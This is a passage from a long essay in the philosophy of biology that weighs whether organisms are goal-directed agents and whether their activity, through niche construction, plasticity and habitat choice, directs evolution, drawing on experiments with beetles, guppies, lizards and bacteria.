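DiFrisco and Gawne add that non-living systems also switch between states. In the Belousov–Zhabotinsky reaction, a mixture of chemicals can change colour rhythmically and produce moving patterns. A thin layer of liquid heated from below can form regular cells of rising and sinking fluid, called Bénard cells. Both systems can switch between patterns depending on their internal state, what is done to them and chance. If switching between states is enough for agency, these systems seem to have it too.

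Defenders can reply that switching isn't enough, since the heated liquid gains nothing by changing its pattern, while the bacterium usually gets food by switching sugars. That is a fair answer, but the *lac* operon is still a poor example of an agent pursuing a goal. Biologists often switch it on with artificial molecules that resemble lactose but that the cell cannot digest. The cell keeps making the enzymes as long as these molecules are present, although they bring it no food. On Walsh's account, an agent would have acted differently if a different action had served its goal. People can also mistake something inedible for food, but they stop eating it when they notice the mistake.

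DiFrisco and Gawne are therefore right about this switch. *Stentor*, a single-celled pond organism, is a harder case for them. It tries one way of escaping an irritant and then another, and although this behaviour also has a mechanism, it depends partly on whether earlier responses worked.

### Why people see purposes

DiFrisco and Gawne also offer a psychological explanation of why agency appeals to people. They think we habitually look for intentions, which helps us deal with each other, but we also do it with things that have no intentions.

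One piece of evidence comes from Heider and Simmel, who showed 34 people a film of moving shapes and asked them simply to write down what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms. The others described the shapes as living things, usually people.

In 2020, Roberts and colleagues asked people to judge explanations that cite a purpose as true or false, either within 3.2 seconds or without hurrying. Some explanations were reasonable, such as that schools exist to help people learn. Others were not, such as that the Earth has an ozone layer to protect it from ultraviolet light. When participants had time to think, those who believed in supernatural beings with intentions accepted more of the unreasonable explanations. The hurried and unhurried answers of non-religious participants differed more, which suggests that they are also drawn to such explanations but reject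 them on reflection.

Scientific training doesn't remove the habit. In a 2013 study, Deborah Kelemen and colleagues gave a similar test to physical scientists at leading American universities. The scientists accepted fewer of the unreasonable explanations than people outside academia did, but they too accepted more when they had to answer quickly.

These studies are a good reason to distrust our first impressions, but they don't show that organisms lack goals. Suppose that people see a goal in 95 per cent of the things that have one and in 60 per cent of the things that don't. If we began by thinking it equally likely that a bacterium has a goal or doesn't, learning that it looks goal-directed should raise our estimate to

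0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.6) ≈ 61 per cent

The impression that organisms are agents counts slightly in favour of the view that they are. DiFrisco and Gawne accept that the psychological findings don't by themselves make it wrong to view organisms as agents. We can learn little about how often people are wrong about living things from their mistakes about the ozone layer, which isn't alive.

Ball reads Heider and Simmel's experiment differently. He argues that they designed the movements in their film to suggest a story, so viewers are right to sense a purpose behind them and are wrong only if they attribute it to the triangles. He adds that if we saw particles of matter moving like this by themselves, we would reasonably expect to find some way of sensing and responding inside them. This is a good point about the film, but it supports looking for a mechanism, which DiFrisco and Gawne would also do.

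### Whether agency has to explain anything

DiFrisco and Gawne say that calling the body an agent with the goal of healing doesn't help explain why skin heals after a cut. We can detect the goal only by watching what the body does, and it doesn't explain why healing sometimes goes wrong, as in the growth of tumours. Biologists explain healing by the signals that pass between cells, from the first clotting of the blood to the rebuilding of the tissue. Selection has adjusted these signals in ways that help the animal survive.

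Ball's main reply is that DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival to explanations by mechanism and selection, when it is one of the things that need explaining. Photosynthesis consists of molecules absorbing light and passing on electrons, but nobody concludes that it isn't real or that biologists should stop using the word. The melting of ice and the growth of a hand in an embryo are also real, although we can describe both in terms of smaller things.

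Ball also thinks that selection "delivers" goal-directedness without explaining how it works. We can know that hunger is an adaptation, for example, without knowing how the brain represents it or what a hungry animal will do. We can't predict from selection whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare either, since the fox may be busy with its cubs or judge that the hare is too far away. Ball concludes that adaptation as such predicts nothing. This goes too far, because ideas about adaptation have led to successful predictions, as with genomic imprinting. His argument also answers only half of DiFrisco and Gawne's view, since they expect the study of mechanisms to explain what the fox does.

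The comparison with photosynthesis is a good answer to the claim that agency can't be real if it has a mechanism, but it is less convincing as a defence of the concept's usefulness. Biologists know what photosynthesis consists of and can measure whether a leaf is doing it, but they have no agreed way to measure agency. Even according to Quanta Magazine's essay, which is sympathetic to the idea, a proper theory of agency doesn't yet exist. In the same essay, Henry Potter suggests that the best way to make agency scientific would be to develop measures of its different dimensions.

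Ball says that a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, pursues its target as truly as a fox pursues a hare. But a phage cannot propel itself through water. It drifts until it bumps into a bacterium. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium would have been a much better example, and a clear definition of agency ought to distinguish between the two.

### Whether the critics misread their opponents

Sultan told Quanta Magazine that DiFrisco and Gawne had misunderstood what she and her colleagues were proposing. She described organisms' agency as "the physical outcomes of natural processes". DiFrisco and Gawne had defined it as a capacity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

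She is right that agency is a product of evolution. In a passage that Coyne quotes on Why Evolution Is True, she and her co-authors write that living systems "have evolved to be robust, responsive, flexible" and able to regulate themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the view that selection can't explain agency. But in the same paper they also write that a system as a whole modulates the activities of its parts as it pursues its goals, and they treat this as calling for more than mechanistic explanation. DiFrisco and Gawne are therefore answering a claim that she and her co-authors do make, and their nerve cell example is a strong reply to it.

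Sultan and her colleagues also reject the charge that their explanations are circular. Saying that a plant grew longer roots because of its agency would be circular if the longer roots were the only evidence of that agency. The prediction that knotweeds prevented from thinning their leaves will compensate in some other way avoids this problem because it could turn out to be false, but a biologist could make the same prediction without using the word "agency".

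Some other defenders do hold something close to the view that DiFrisco and Gawne attack, though fewer than their paper suggests. DiFrisco and Gawne cite Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé, who hold that agency is inherent in all life, as proposing a kind of explanation distinct from causal and mechanistic explanation.

Bourrat and Barron take a position between the two sides. They distinguish strong teleology, which only goals could explain even in principle, from weak teleology, which mechanisms could also explain. They reject the strong kind in biology but accept the weak kind for things that can keep themselves going and reproduce, including most organisms and many single cells. They therefore agree with DiFrisco and Gawne about mechanism but allow that a bacterium may have goals while a heart does not.

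They also give an example of how talk of goals can mislead. Biologists used to see worker bees as the queen's servants, there to rear her young. This view hid a more complicated relationship, in which the workers collectively control the queen. The biologists' mistake was to give the workers the wrong goal, which is a reason to use such explanations carefully but not to give them up.

### Whether the idea has led to discoveries

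DiFrisco and Gawne end by challenging defenders of agency to show what the idea can do for biological research that existing explanations can't do better.

In *Mind Everywhere*, Levin and Resnik (2026) consider a similar objection, that there may be no real research programme here. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies how cells use electrical signals to coordinate the growth of bodies. He and David Resnik argue that biologists should treat groups of cells as having goals whenever this helps to predict and control what they do. They claim that, by borrowing ideas from the study of behaviour, researchers made discoveries that biologists who knew all about the molecules had not made. They don't claim that these discoveries conflict with molecular biology.

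In one example, researchers applied a treatment for the first 24 hours of a vertebrate leg's regrowth, and the leg then grew for a year and a half without further intervention. Levin and Resnik regard such a large result from so little effort as a sign that the cells are solving the problem themselves. But a small trigger can start a complicated process that can be explained without referring to goals, as when thyroid tissue makes young tadpoles grow legs early. If Levin's way of thinking led researchers to the treatment, that counts in its favour, but it doesn't settle how the treatment works.

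This is still a more direct answer to the challenge than Ball's or Sultan's, because it points to experiments. But Levin and Resnik say that a system has a goal whenever it is useful to treat it as having one, and that the detection of agency is "observer-dependent (not objective)". They count a thermostat as an agent. By these standards, successful experiments would show only that it is useful to treat cells as agents. DiFrisco and Gawne would then have to give up their claim that the idea is unproductive, but they could still deny that cells are agents in any deeper sense.

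Levin and Resnik's most interesting example is a flatworm that loses its head when placed in a solution of barium, which blocks the movement of potassium that its cells depend on. The worm then increases the activity of only a handful of genes and grows a new head that can tolerate barium. Levin and Resnik describe barium as a completely new kind of stress for these animals. If they are right, the flatworm comes closer than the knotweeds did to what Coyne asked for, an organism that adapts to a change its ancestors could not have met. But selection may have given flatworms a general way of coping with an imbalance of salts in their cells, and barium may simply trigger it. To find out, biologists would have to discover how the worm arrives at the right genes out of the thousands it has.

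## Whether organisms' activity changes how populations evolve

A flatworm that copes with barium changes only its own body. Many defenders of agency also claim that organisms' activity changes how populations evolve, and that standard evolutionary theory gives this effect too little weight. Biologists have tested parts of this claim, often without mentioning agency.

### The call for an extended synthesis

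In 2014 *Nature* published a pair of opposing essays, *Does evolutionary theory need a rethink?* Kevin Laland and colleagues answered "yes, urgently", while Gregory Wray, Hopi Hoekstra and colleagues answered "no, all is well". Laland's team proposed an extended evolutionary synthesis, in which four facts about organisms help to cause evolution as well as resulting from it:

- Organisms develop in ways that produce some forms more readily than others, which biologists call developmental bias.
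- They are plastic, so their surroundings help to shape their traits.
- They modify their environments.
- They pass on more than genes, including learned behaviour, chemical marks on DNA and altered surroundings.

Cichlid fishes evolved separately in Lake Malawi and Lake Tanganyika, yet both lakes have species with fleshy lips, bulging foreheads or short, strong jaws. The standard explanation is that similar conditions favoured similar variants in each lake. Laland and colleagues think this requires an extraordinary coincidence. They suggest that cichlids develop these forms readily, so selection had the same variants to act on in both lakes.

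Wray and colleagues reply that they study all four phenomena themselves and consider them important. They regard these phenomena as additions to the basic processes of evolution, such as natural selection and mutation. The phenomena can alter evolution in some circumstances, but evolution can happen without them.

Both teams accept that natural selection produces adaptations, that organisms modify their environments and so change the selection they face, and that plastic responses often help an organism survive. The teams disagree about how often plasticity and developmental bias steer adaptation, and about whether niche construction should count as an evolutionary process.

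A termite mound and a volcanic eruption both change the selection on animals nearby. Laland's team considers them fundamentally different, because an eruption happens whatever organisms do, whereas termites build and regulate their mounds in much the same way in every generation. Douglas Futuyma, an American evolutionary biologist, doesn't think this difference makes such building, called niche construction, a process like selection. Laland quotes him in *Organism-Constructed Environments are Different* as saying that niche construction can cause natural selection but "is not itself an evolutionary process, any more than a changing environment is". In *Evolutionary biology today and the call for an extended synthesis* (2017), Futuyma adds that selection remains the only known cause of an increase in fitness.

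Advocates of the extended synthesis disagree about how much it would change evolutionary theory. The Royal Society's *Redefining evolutionary biology* (2015) presents it as an alternative way of thinking that doesn't replace the traditional one. Müller's *Why an extended evolutionary synthesis is necessary* (2017) claims that it differs from the Modern Synthesis in its core logic and in what it can predict. Lala (formerly Laland) and four co-authors argue in *Evolution Evolving* (2024) that how organisms develop helps explain both adaptation and the diversity of life.

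### Where the predictions differ

Critics had asked for new predictions. In *More on how and why*, Laland and his co-authors admitted that campaigners for change still resembled "a disorganized protest movement", and they later drew up a list of predictions. The table gives the main contrasts from *How the EES differs from the Modern Synthesis*, a page by supporters of the extended synthesis.

| Question | Traditional expectation | Extended synthesis |
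|---|---|---|
| What changes first when a population adapts? | Genes | Traits can change first and genes later |
| What are new variants like? | Random in direction, and mostly neutral or slightly harmful | Often functional, and biased in some directions |
| Why do separate populations evolve the same forms? | Similar selection | Similar selection, developmental bias or niche construction |
| Do environments that organisms modify change in a special way? | Not systematically | Yes, they tend to suit the organisms that modify them, or their descendants |

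Wray's team calls Laland's picture of standard theory a caricature, so few working biologists may hold the views in the middle column. Several claims in the right column are hard to refute. One good example would confirm that traits "can" change before genes, but it wouldn't show how often this happens. The question about modified environments is more useful because the two columns contain opposite answers that biologists can check.

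Laland and others set out to do so in a project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with funding from the John Templeton Foundation. Their final report, Extended Evolutionary Synthesis (2022), lists 92 researchers and more than 200 papers.

### Causes that run in both directions

*The extended evolutionary synthesis* (Laland, Uller and colleagues, 2015) gives a central place to reciprocal causation, in which organisms change the environment that selects them. An effect of selection in one generation can therefore be a cause of selection in a later one. Lewontin's equations also describe the organism and the environment as each affecting the other.

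Svensson (2017) replies in *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* that evolutionary biologists have used such feedback in their models for decades. One of his examples is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have about as many males as females. Suppose a population of 40 males and 80 females has 240 offspring. Each offspring has one father and one mother, so males have six offspring on average and females have three. Parents who produce more sons than usual will therefore have more grandchildren, and genes for producing more sons will spread. This makes males more common, which shrinks their advantage until the sexes are equal in number.

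In Fisher's example, a type does worse as it becomes more common, but feedback can also help a type as it spreads. If females prefer males with long tails, their young can inherit genes for both the tail and the preference. As the preference spreads, long tails become more of an advantage, and as long tails spread, so does the preference inherited with them. Svensson notes that predators and prey, or parasites and hosts, also change the selection on each other. He concludes that the main challenge is to measure this reciprocal causation in nature, and that biologists already have good tools for doing so.

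He is right that standard theory can represent reciprocal causation. His examples also show that reciprocal causation doesn't require agency. In Fisher's sex-ratio model, the feedback comes entirely from how common each sex is, so no animal has to respond to the shortage of males.

Defenders of niche construction can reply that a model may include what organisms do without treating it as a cause. Earthworms, for example, live in soil that earlier worms have worked. Niche Construction's *Multiple routes to adaptation* says that an orthodox biologist would attribute the worms' adaptation to this soil to selection, and the burrowing to past selection. But earlier burrowing produced the conditions for that past selection too. As we trace the history back, we keep finding both burrowing and selection, which neither side denies.

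The remaining disagreement is partly about words. Lewens (2019), in *The Extended Evolutionary Synthesis*, separates disputes about facts, such as how common epigenetic inheritance is, from disputes about the history of the Modern Synthesis and about what counts as an evolutionary process. Experiments can show whether selection works differently in environments that organisms have made, but not whether burrowing counts as an evolutionary process.

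### Behavioural drive and the Baldwin effect

The idea that behaviour can lead evolution, as in behavioural drive, is much older than the extended synthesis. Mayr thought that animals often took up a new habit or habitat before their bodies evolved to suit it.

Behaviour can also slow evolution. For example, lizards that move into the shade when it is hot face weaker selection for greater heat tolerance. Biologists call this behavioural inertia, or the Bogert effect, after the zoologist Charles Bogert, who suggested it in 1949.

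The Baldwin effect, which the psychologist James Mark Baldwin described in 1896, begins with learning or another kind of plasticity:

1. Conditions change, and some individuals survive because they can learn a new skill or adjust their bodies.
2. Their survival gives the population time to adapt.
3. Selection favours inherited variants that make the new trait quicker or cheaper to acquire.
4. Eventually the trait may develop with little or no learning.

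Parents don't pass on what they have learned. Learning affects evolution by changing which inherited variants are useful.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple simulation of how learning affects evolution in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). Each organism has 20 genes, each controlling one connection in its nervous system. A gene can set its connection correctly, set it wrongly or leave it open to learning. Only the complete correct set is useful. Without learning, an organism whose genes are equally likely to be right or wrong has about a one in a million chance (1 in 2²⁰) of having that set, and selection cannot favour organisms that come close.

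Now let each organism make 1,000 random guesses at its open connections, and stop when it finds the correct set. With ten genes correct and ten open, it has a chance of 1 in 1,024 on each guess, and its chance of succeeding at some point is

1 − (1 − 1/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 62 per cent

An organism with 15 correct genes and five open ones needs only 32 guesses on average. Organisms that succeed sooner have more offspring, so selection favors each additional correct gene. In the simulation, wrong genes soon disappeared and correct ones spread.

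The organisms in this model have very little agency. They guess at random and need only be able to keep a guess that works. The model shows that even such crude learning can change the course of evolution, but not that it often does so in nature.

The biologist Conrad Waddington produced a related effect, genetic assimilation, in fruit flies in the 1950s. When he heated the pupae, some developed wings without a particular vein. He bred from these flies for many generations, and eventually some flies lacked the vein without any heating. Wray's team accepts that genetic assimilation happens, but says biologists have documented few cases outside the laboratory.

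### Selection in environments that organisms make

The website Niche Construction gives three criteria for showing that niche construction has affected evolution. Organisms must substantially change an environment, the change must alter selection on some population, and that population must evolve in response. Most studies test only one or two of these.

In the broadest study, *Niche Construction Affects the Variability and Strength of Natural Selection*, Clark, Deffner and colleagues (2019) compared selection from sources that organisms regulate, such as nests and burrows, with selection from sources they don't, such as the weather. They predicted that regulated sources would produce weaker and less variable selection, because nests and burrows keep conditions within limits organisms can tolerate.

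The data were selection gradients from published studies of wild populations. A gradient measures how strongly a trait affects an organism's reproductive success when the other measured traits are held constant. If the gradient for leg length is 0.2, an animal whose legs are one standard deviation longer than average will leave about 20 per cent more offspring than average.

Two researchers who had not published on niche construction classified the sources without seeing the gradients, and they nearly always agreed. One of their co-authors, John Endler, described himself as a sceptic of the theory. The data on year-to-year changes consisted of 1,045 gradients from 26 studies of 24 species. Only 48 of these gradients, from three studies, came from purely constructed sources, so the main analysis combined these 48 with the much larger number of cases in which organisms and outside forces both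 played a part.

The results differed in strength:

- Selection varied much less from year to year when organisms had constructed at least part of its source. The 99 per cent credible intervals of the two estimates didn't overlap, which Clark and colleagues count as very strong evidence.
- Selection was also weaker on average, but the estimates for the two kinds of source partly overlapped.
- It seemed to vary less from place to place as well, but this evidence was poor. The difference went the wrong way when they used only studies that had measured both kinds of source.

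The result for variation over time held in 98.3 per cent of simulations in which the researchers deliberately misclassified a tenth of the data. But the original classifications often relied on what field biologists believed was causing selection, and simulations cannot show how often those biologists were mistaken.

This is good evidence that constructed environments differ from others, as the extended synthesis predicts, but much weaker evidence that construction directs evolution. If 40 per cent of the variation in a trait is due to inherited differences whose effects add up, a gradient of 0.05 moves the population's average by 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 standard deviations per generation, or 0.2 over ten generations. If the gradient alternates between 0.05 and −0.05, the average doesn't change in the long run. Clark and colleagues report that gradients from constructed sources are small and often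 fluctuate around zero, which is closer to the alternating case. Organisms seem mainly to be protecting themselves from selection. Laland acknowledges that the study doesn't prove that niche construction biases evolution.

The theory also predicts that a new kind of construction will sometimes strengthen selection. Such an effect would be better evidence of steering, but the researchers found only eight suitable gradients, too few to analyse.

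Calling the organisms agents added little to this study. Its prediction came from the fact that nests and burrows regulate conditions, and it would be the same if the builders were machines. The reduction in variability also appeared when another species had made the environment. Some monitor lizards, for example, lay their eggs in termite mounds, which keep the eggs warm as a lizard's own nest might. The reduction was slightly larger when a species had made the environment itself.

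### What dung beetles do to their dung

Armin Moczek, one of the biologists behind the agency perspective, has studied niche construction in dung beetles. A mother buries a ball of dung and leaves a single egg in it, along with some of her faeces, which contain microbes from her gut. The larva eats the dung, defecates, and works its faeces back into the ball. This may spread microbes that make the dung easier to digest.

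Schwab, Casasa and Moczek (2017), in *Evidence of developmental niche construction in dung beetles*, removed these modifications and watched how larvae of several species developed. The effect on growth differed between species. In general, the beetles' body proportions changed and the sexes differed less. In at least one species, females also reproduced less successfully.

The experiment shows that the beetles' modifications affect the beetles that grow up with them, which is different from changing selection. *Why developmental niche construction is not selective niche construction* uses "selective niche construction" only for changes to the conditions that determine which variants do better. A ball of well-worked dung might help all larvae equally and leave selection unchanged.

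A later experiment bears more directly on evolution. Rohner and Moczek (2024), in *Vertically inherited microbiota and environment modifying behaviours conceal genetic variation in dung beetle life history*, again raised larvae without their mother's microbes and without the changes larvae normally make to their surroundings. This increased the heritability of development time (the share of its variation that comes from additive genetic differences) but not that of body size.

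Heritability matters because a population's response to selection depends on it:

R = h²S

In the breeder's equation, R = h²S, R is the change in a trait's average in the next generation, h² is the trait's heritability, and S is the difference between the average of the individuals that breed and the average of the whole population. Suppose that genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance to development time and everything else contributes 6, so h² is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4. If S is 2 days, R is 0.8 days. If construction keeps half of the genetic variance from affecting development time, h² falls to 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25 and R to 0.5 days.

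Construction could also have the opposite effect by evening out the larvae's surroundings. If this reduced the other variance from 6 to 4, h² would rise to 0.5 and R to 1 day. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* (Fogarty and Wade, 2022) shows with mathematical models that such effects on heritability can considerably change the pace of evolution, separately from any effect on selection.

The beetle experiments therefore support the broader claim that what organisms do can affect both the strength of selection and how much inherited variation is available to it, though nobody observed a population evolving in these experiments. Thinking of larvae as active builders may have suggested the experiments, but the researchers used the ordinary method of removing a suspected cause and seeing what changed.

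A fish in Lake Tanganyika may let biologists test in the wild whether organisms' activity changes how populations evolve. *Neolamprologus multifasciatus* lives among empty snail shells. In some parts of the lake bed its activity has left the shells in clusters, while elsewhere they form a continuous layer. *Habitat Differences in Resource Density and Distribution Affect Ecology and Life History* compares the two habitats to study how the fish are affected by their own changes to the lake bed. Because both habitats occur repeatedly in the same lake, biologists can compare selection in each. They would still have to show that the populations differ genetically as a result.

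### Whether plastic responses come first

If plasticity leads evolution, organisms in a new environment should change in ways that selection can then build on. Noble, Radersma and Uller (2019) tested part of this idea in *Plastic responses to novel environments are biased towards phenotype dimensions with high additive genetic variation*. They combined published studies that measured both how traits changed in a new environment and how inherited variation was spread across the same traits.

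A plant species might grow taller and produce thinner leaves in an unfamiliar soil. Selection can readily reinforce or reverse this change if the species' inherited variation also runs mainly from short plants with thick leaves to tall plants with thin ones, but not if nearly all of that variation is in flower size. The meta-analysis found that plastic changes tended to go in directions with plenty of inherited variation.

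We would expect this if plasticity led evolution, but there is another explanation. A plant's development may allow height and leaf thickness to change together more easily than separately, whether the cause is new soil or a mutation. A population might then evolve in that direction even if plasticity contributed nothing. Noble and his co-authors point out that it is hard to distinguish these two possibilities from their result. The result also doesn't show whether the plants' responses were useful, so it can't support the idea that the plants were pursuing a goal.

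In *Non-adaptive plasticity potentiates rapid adaptive evolution of gene expression in nature*, Ghalambor, Hoke and colleagues (2015) tested how the usefulness of organisms' responses to their environment affects evolution. They moved guppies from a stream in Trinidad with dangerous predators to streams without those predators. After three or four generations, they reared descendants of the transplanted fish and fish from the original population under controlled conditions and compared gene activity in their brains. The activity of 135 gene products had evolved in the same direction in the transplanted populations and in a native population that lived without the predators.

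They also reared guppies from the original stream without any sign of predators, to see how gene activity responded before any evolution. In 89 per cent of the 135 genes, the plastic response was opposite to the change that later evolved. The guppies' first response seems to have been maladaptive, and selection then reversed it.

Comparisons like this one can exaggerate such reversals. Let a gene's measured activity be a₀ in original fish reared with signs of predators, a₁ in original fish reared without them, and d in transplanted fish reared without them. The plastic change is a₁ − a₀, and the evolved change is d − a₁. If measurement error makes a₁ too high, the plastic change will be too high and the evolved change too low. If nothing had really changed and all three measurements had independent errors of the same size, the two measured changes would have a correlation of −½, and two-thirds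 of genes would appear to reverse direction. The proportion would be higher among genes chosen for a large evolved change. Some of the 89 per cent may therefore be a statistical artefact.

Even so, the guppy results are a reason not to assume that plastic responses bring organisms closer to what selection favours. A harmful response moves them further away, and this can also speed up evolution. The organisms' response then still affects how the population evolves, but it would be odd to say that the organisms directed the result. The study measured gene activity in the brain, so it doesn't show whether plastic changes in behaviour or anatomy are usually more helpful.

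### Choosing where to live

Organisms can also alter the selection they face by moving. *How Individualized Niches Arise* distinguishes this choice of surroundings from niche construction, in which an individual changes its surroundings, and from plasticity, in which it changes itself. The difference matters for experiments because a biologist has to prevent a different activity in each case.

In *Biased movement drives local cryptic coloration on distinct urban pavements*, Edelaar, Baños-Villalba and colleagues (2019) studied choice in ground-dwelling grasshoppers that had colonised an urban area with four colours of road and paving. The grasshoppers roughly matched the colour of the surface they were on. The likely explanations were that predators had eaten the ones that stood out, that the insects had changed colour, or that they had moved to matching ground.

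The researchers painted some grasshoppers and found that the insects more often used surfaces that resembled their new colour. Too few insects died for predators to have produced the match, and changes of colour contributed almost nothing, so the match came mainly from the grasshoppers' movement.

Suppose that 100 dark and 100 pale grasshoppers live on two patches, one dark and one pale. If they settle at random, each patch will have about 50 of each colour. If 80 per cent of each colour choose the matching patch instead, 80 per cent of the insects on the dark patch will be dark, compared with 20 per cent on the pale patch. If colour is inherited, the two groups will then differ genetically, even though no insect has died or reproduced. Choice has sorted the insects by colour, but half of the total population is still dark. If the insects also mate where they settle, the two groups may begin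 to evolve apart.

Edelaar's team concluded that individuals are selective agents as well as targets of selection, because they select their environments. The idea of an agent helps make sense of this experiment. Grasshoppers might have matched their surroundings because dark ones inherited a fixed preference for dark ground. In that case, a dark insect painted pale would have kept to dark ground. If it was choosing by how well it matched, it should have moved to pale ground. The painted insects behaved more as if they were choosing by match, responding to a colour that an experimenter had just given them. A biologist could have made the same prediction by supposing that the insect compares two visual signals, so the word "agent" wasn't essential.

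*Thermoregulatory Behavior Simultaneously Promotes and Forestalls Evolution in a Tropical Lizard* (Muñoz and Losos, 2018) shows that one choice can prevent evolution in some traits and promote it in others. The study compared related *Anolis* lizards at different altitudes on the Caribbean island of Hispaniola. In the cold air high in the mountains, the lizards spend much of their time on boulders, where they can warm up in the sun. They have therefore kept much the same physiology as lizards in the warm lowlands, but their skulls and limbs have evolved to suit life on boulders.

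Behaviour can't protect the lizards from cold at night, when there is no sunshine to move into, so those in the mountains have to endure it. In earlier work, Muñoz and colleagues found that tolerance of cold has evolved much more than tolerance of heat in this group.

The lizard study is strong evidence that behaviour can have opposite effects on different traits, but it compares living populations, so the order of events is inferred. Losos, Schoener and colleagues (2006) tested a similar idea by experiment in *Rapid Temporal Reversal in Predator-Driven Natural Selection*. They introduced a larger, ground-dwelling lizard that eats brown anoles to six of 12 tiny islands in the Bahamas. They expected long-legged anoles to survive better at first, because they run faster. Once the anoles moved onto thin twigs to avoid the predator, short-legged ones should do better, because they move more easily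 there. Selection reversed as predicted within one generation.

The reversal depended on what the anoles did. If they had stayed on the ground, long legs would presumably have remained an advantage. To predict the reversal, a biologist had to know not only that a predator had arrived but also that anoles climb when threatened. It is natural to describe this flexibility as trying to stay safe, but an observed rule of behaviour would have supported the prediction equally well. The experiment measured selection over one generation, not the evolution that might follow.

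### From affecting selection to directing evolution

These studies leave little doubt that organisms' activity affects selection. Laland's team goes further and says organisms "co-direct their own evolution". The word "direct" can mean that organisms' activity determines which way a population evolves, or that organisms guide evolution towards something they aim for.

The mountain lizards illustrate the difference. They move onto boulders and get warm, which is plausibly their goal. That goal explains their activity, and the activity helped determine the direction of their evolution, but the different skulls and limbs their descendants evolved were a side effect that no lizard was aiming for. Defenders of niche construction theory accept this when they say that organisms have no desire to evolve.

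To show even the first kind of direction, biologists need evidence of more than a change in the strength of selection. They could set up many populations with the same genes in the same surroundings, let half of them choose or build, prevent the other half from doing so, and follow them all for generations. If the free populations repeatedly evolved towards one result and the restricted ones towards another, the activity would have caused the difference. If the free populations only evolved more slowly, or each evolved in a different direction, their activity would have affected selection without directing it.

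A critic could accept this result and still credit it to the selection that produced the animals' preferences. To answer that, we need populations that behave differently for non-genetic reasons. Human dairying is probably the best case. Most adult mammals, including most adult humans, can't digest much lactose. The ability became common in several populations that had kept animals for milk, through different mutations in Europe and in parts of Africa. Dairying made these mutations useful, and people learned it from each other, so genes don't explain which groups took it up.

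Dairying didn't fully determine how the ability to digest milk evolved. Evershed and colleagues (2022), in *Dairying, diseases and the evolution of lactase persistence in Europe*, found that Europeans used milk for thousands of years before this ability was common. Famine and disease seemed to explain its spread better than how much milk people used, which explained it poorly. Milk may have caused minor discomfort in healthy people who couldn't digest it but seriously endangered those who were starving.

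Dairying shows that a learned activity can help set the direction of evolution without anyone intending the genetic result. It doesn't show that all organisms are agents, since members of few species learn as much from each other as humans do. Baedke (2020) is sympathetic to giving organisms a larger role, but says in *What's Wrong with Evolutionary Causation?* that biologists still lack a consistent theory of how agents cause evolution. Such a theory would have to distinguish a beetle that changes its surroundings from a lizard that changes only its relation to them.

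An account that treats organisms as agents would also have to make predictions that depend on what the organisms are trying to achieve. Suppose biologists released the same species of lizard on several cold islands, some with sunny boulders and others with sunny tree trunks. If the lizards used whatever was available to keep warm, their limbs should evolve differently on the two kinds of island, while their preferred body temperature stayed the same. Knowing the lizards' goal would tell us which trait should stay constant. A physiologist who knew how lizards regulate their temperature might predict the same thing, so the result would show that the goal is useful for explaining evolution, but not that it is a cause in addition to the physiological mechanism.

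## Whether claims about an organism's goals can be tested

A biologist would have to know that those lizards are trying to keep warm to predict how they would evolve on cold islands. A lizard on a sunny boulder might also be drying off or watching for rivals. Okasha argues that no definition based only on what a system does can pick out one of these goals.

Longer observation doesn't solve the problem, because organisms reliably reach many states that nobody would call their goals. All mammals eventually die, whatever condition they start in and however well they recover from injuries. Land animals stay near the ground and return to it after being lifted. If reaching a state from different starting points and despite disturbances were enough to make it a goal, being on the ground would be a goal of both hares and stones.

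Experiments can rule out some candidate goals. If lizards ignore boulders that researchers have chilled, they probably weren't climbing them to get a better view of their surroundings. It is harder to know how far experiments can narrow the list.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel thought that goal-directed systems have two characteristic properties: persistence, the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity, the tendency to reach the same end from many starting points. His example was human blood, which stays about 90 per cent water whether a person has been drinking or sweating. Nagel's plasticity is almost the reverse of phenotypic plasticity, in which the same starting point leads to different results.

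Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, turn both properties into numbers. Their formula for persistence is

P = (G/N − R) ÷ (1 − R)

N is the number of moves a thing makes, G is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and R is the proportion that would do so by chance. P is 0 if the thing does no better than chance and 1 if every move brings it closer.

They applied this to *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily towards one end. The bacterium swims straight for a while, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction, but its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea compared each bacterium's position every half second. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves went towards the chemical. By chance half would have done so, which gives

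P = (0.523 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.05

They also asked a person to find a heat source under a metal plate by moving one finger along the lines of a grid. At a distance of 7.5 to 10 centimetres from the source, 85 of 120 moves brought the finger closer. The grid limited the possible moves, so R was 0.442 and P was about 0.48. The bacterium scored much lower, but about two extra moves in every hundred are enough to carry a population up the channel.

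To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea plot the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal, and divide 1 by the slope of the line. A thing that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. The bacteria scored 0.71 for reaching a line partway up the channel, and the person scored 0.18. Lee and McShea conclude that persistence and plasticity are partly independent, since the bacteria did worse than the person on persistence but better on plasticity.

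They warn against concluding much from the comparison between species, and the plasticity scores are especially hard to compare. They left out any bacterium that didn't reach the line while the camera was following it. For the person, they measured the starting distance in a straight line but the path in steps along the grid. A source three squares across and four up is 5 units away but takes 7 steps to reach, so even a perfect searcher would score only 5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.71.

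Neither measure can identify a goal, because whoever uses it has to choose the goal first. Lee and McShea say that their scores don't determine whether something is goal-directed, and they chose the bacteria's finishing line arbitrarily. *E. coli* also can't use the chemical in the channel as food. The scores show that the bacteria move towards the chemical, but not whether their goal is food, the chemical itself or a certain state of their receptors.

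The same problem arises with a falling animal, because we have to decide whether the ground is its goal before we can calculate its persistence. R has to include every influence on a thing's movement except those that direct it to its goal. If the ground is the animal's goal, gravity is part of what directs it there and is left out of R, so its persistence is high. Otherwise, gravity belongs in R, and the fall shows no persistence.

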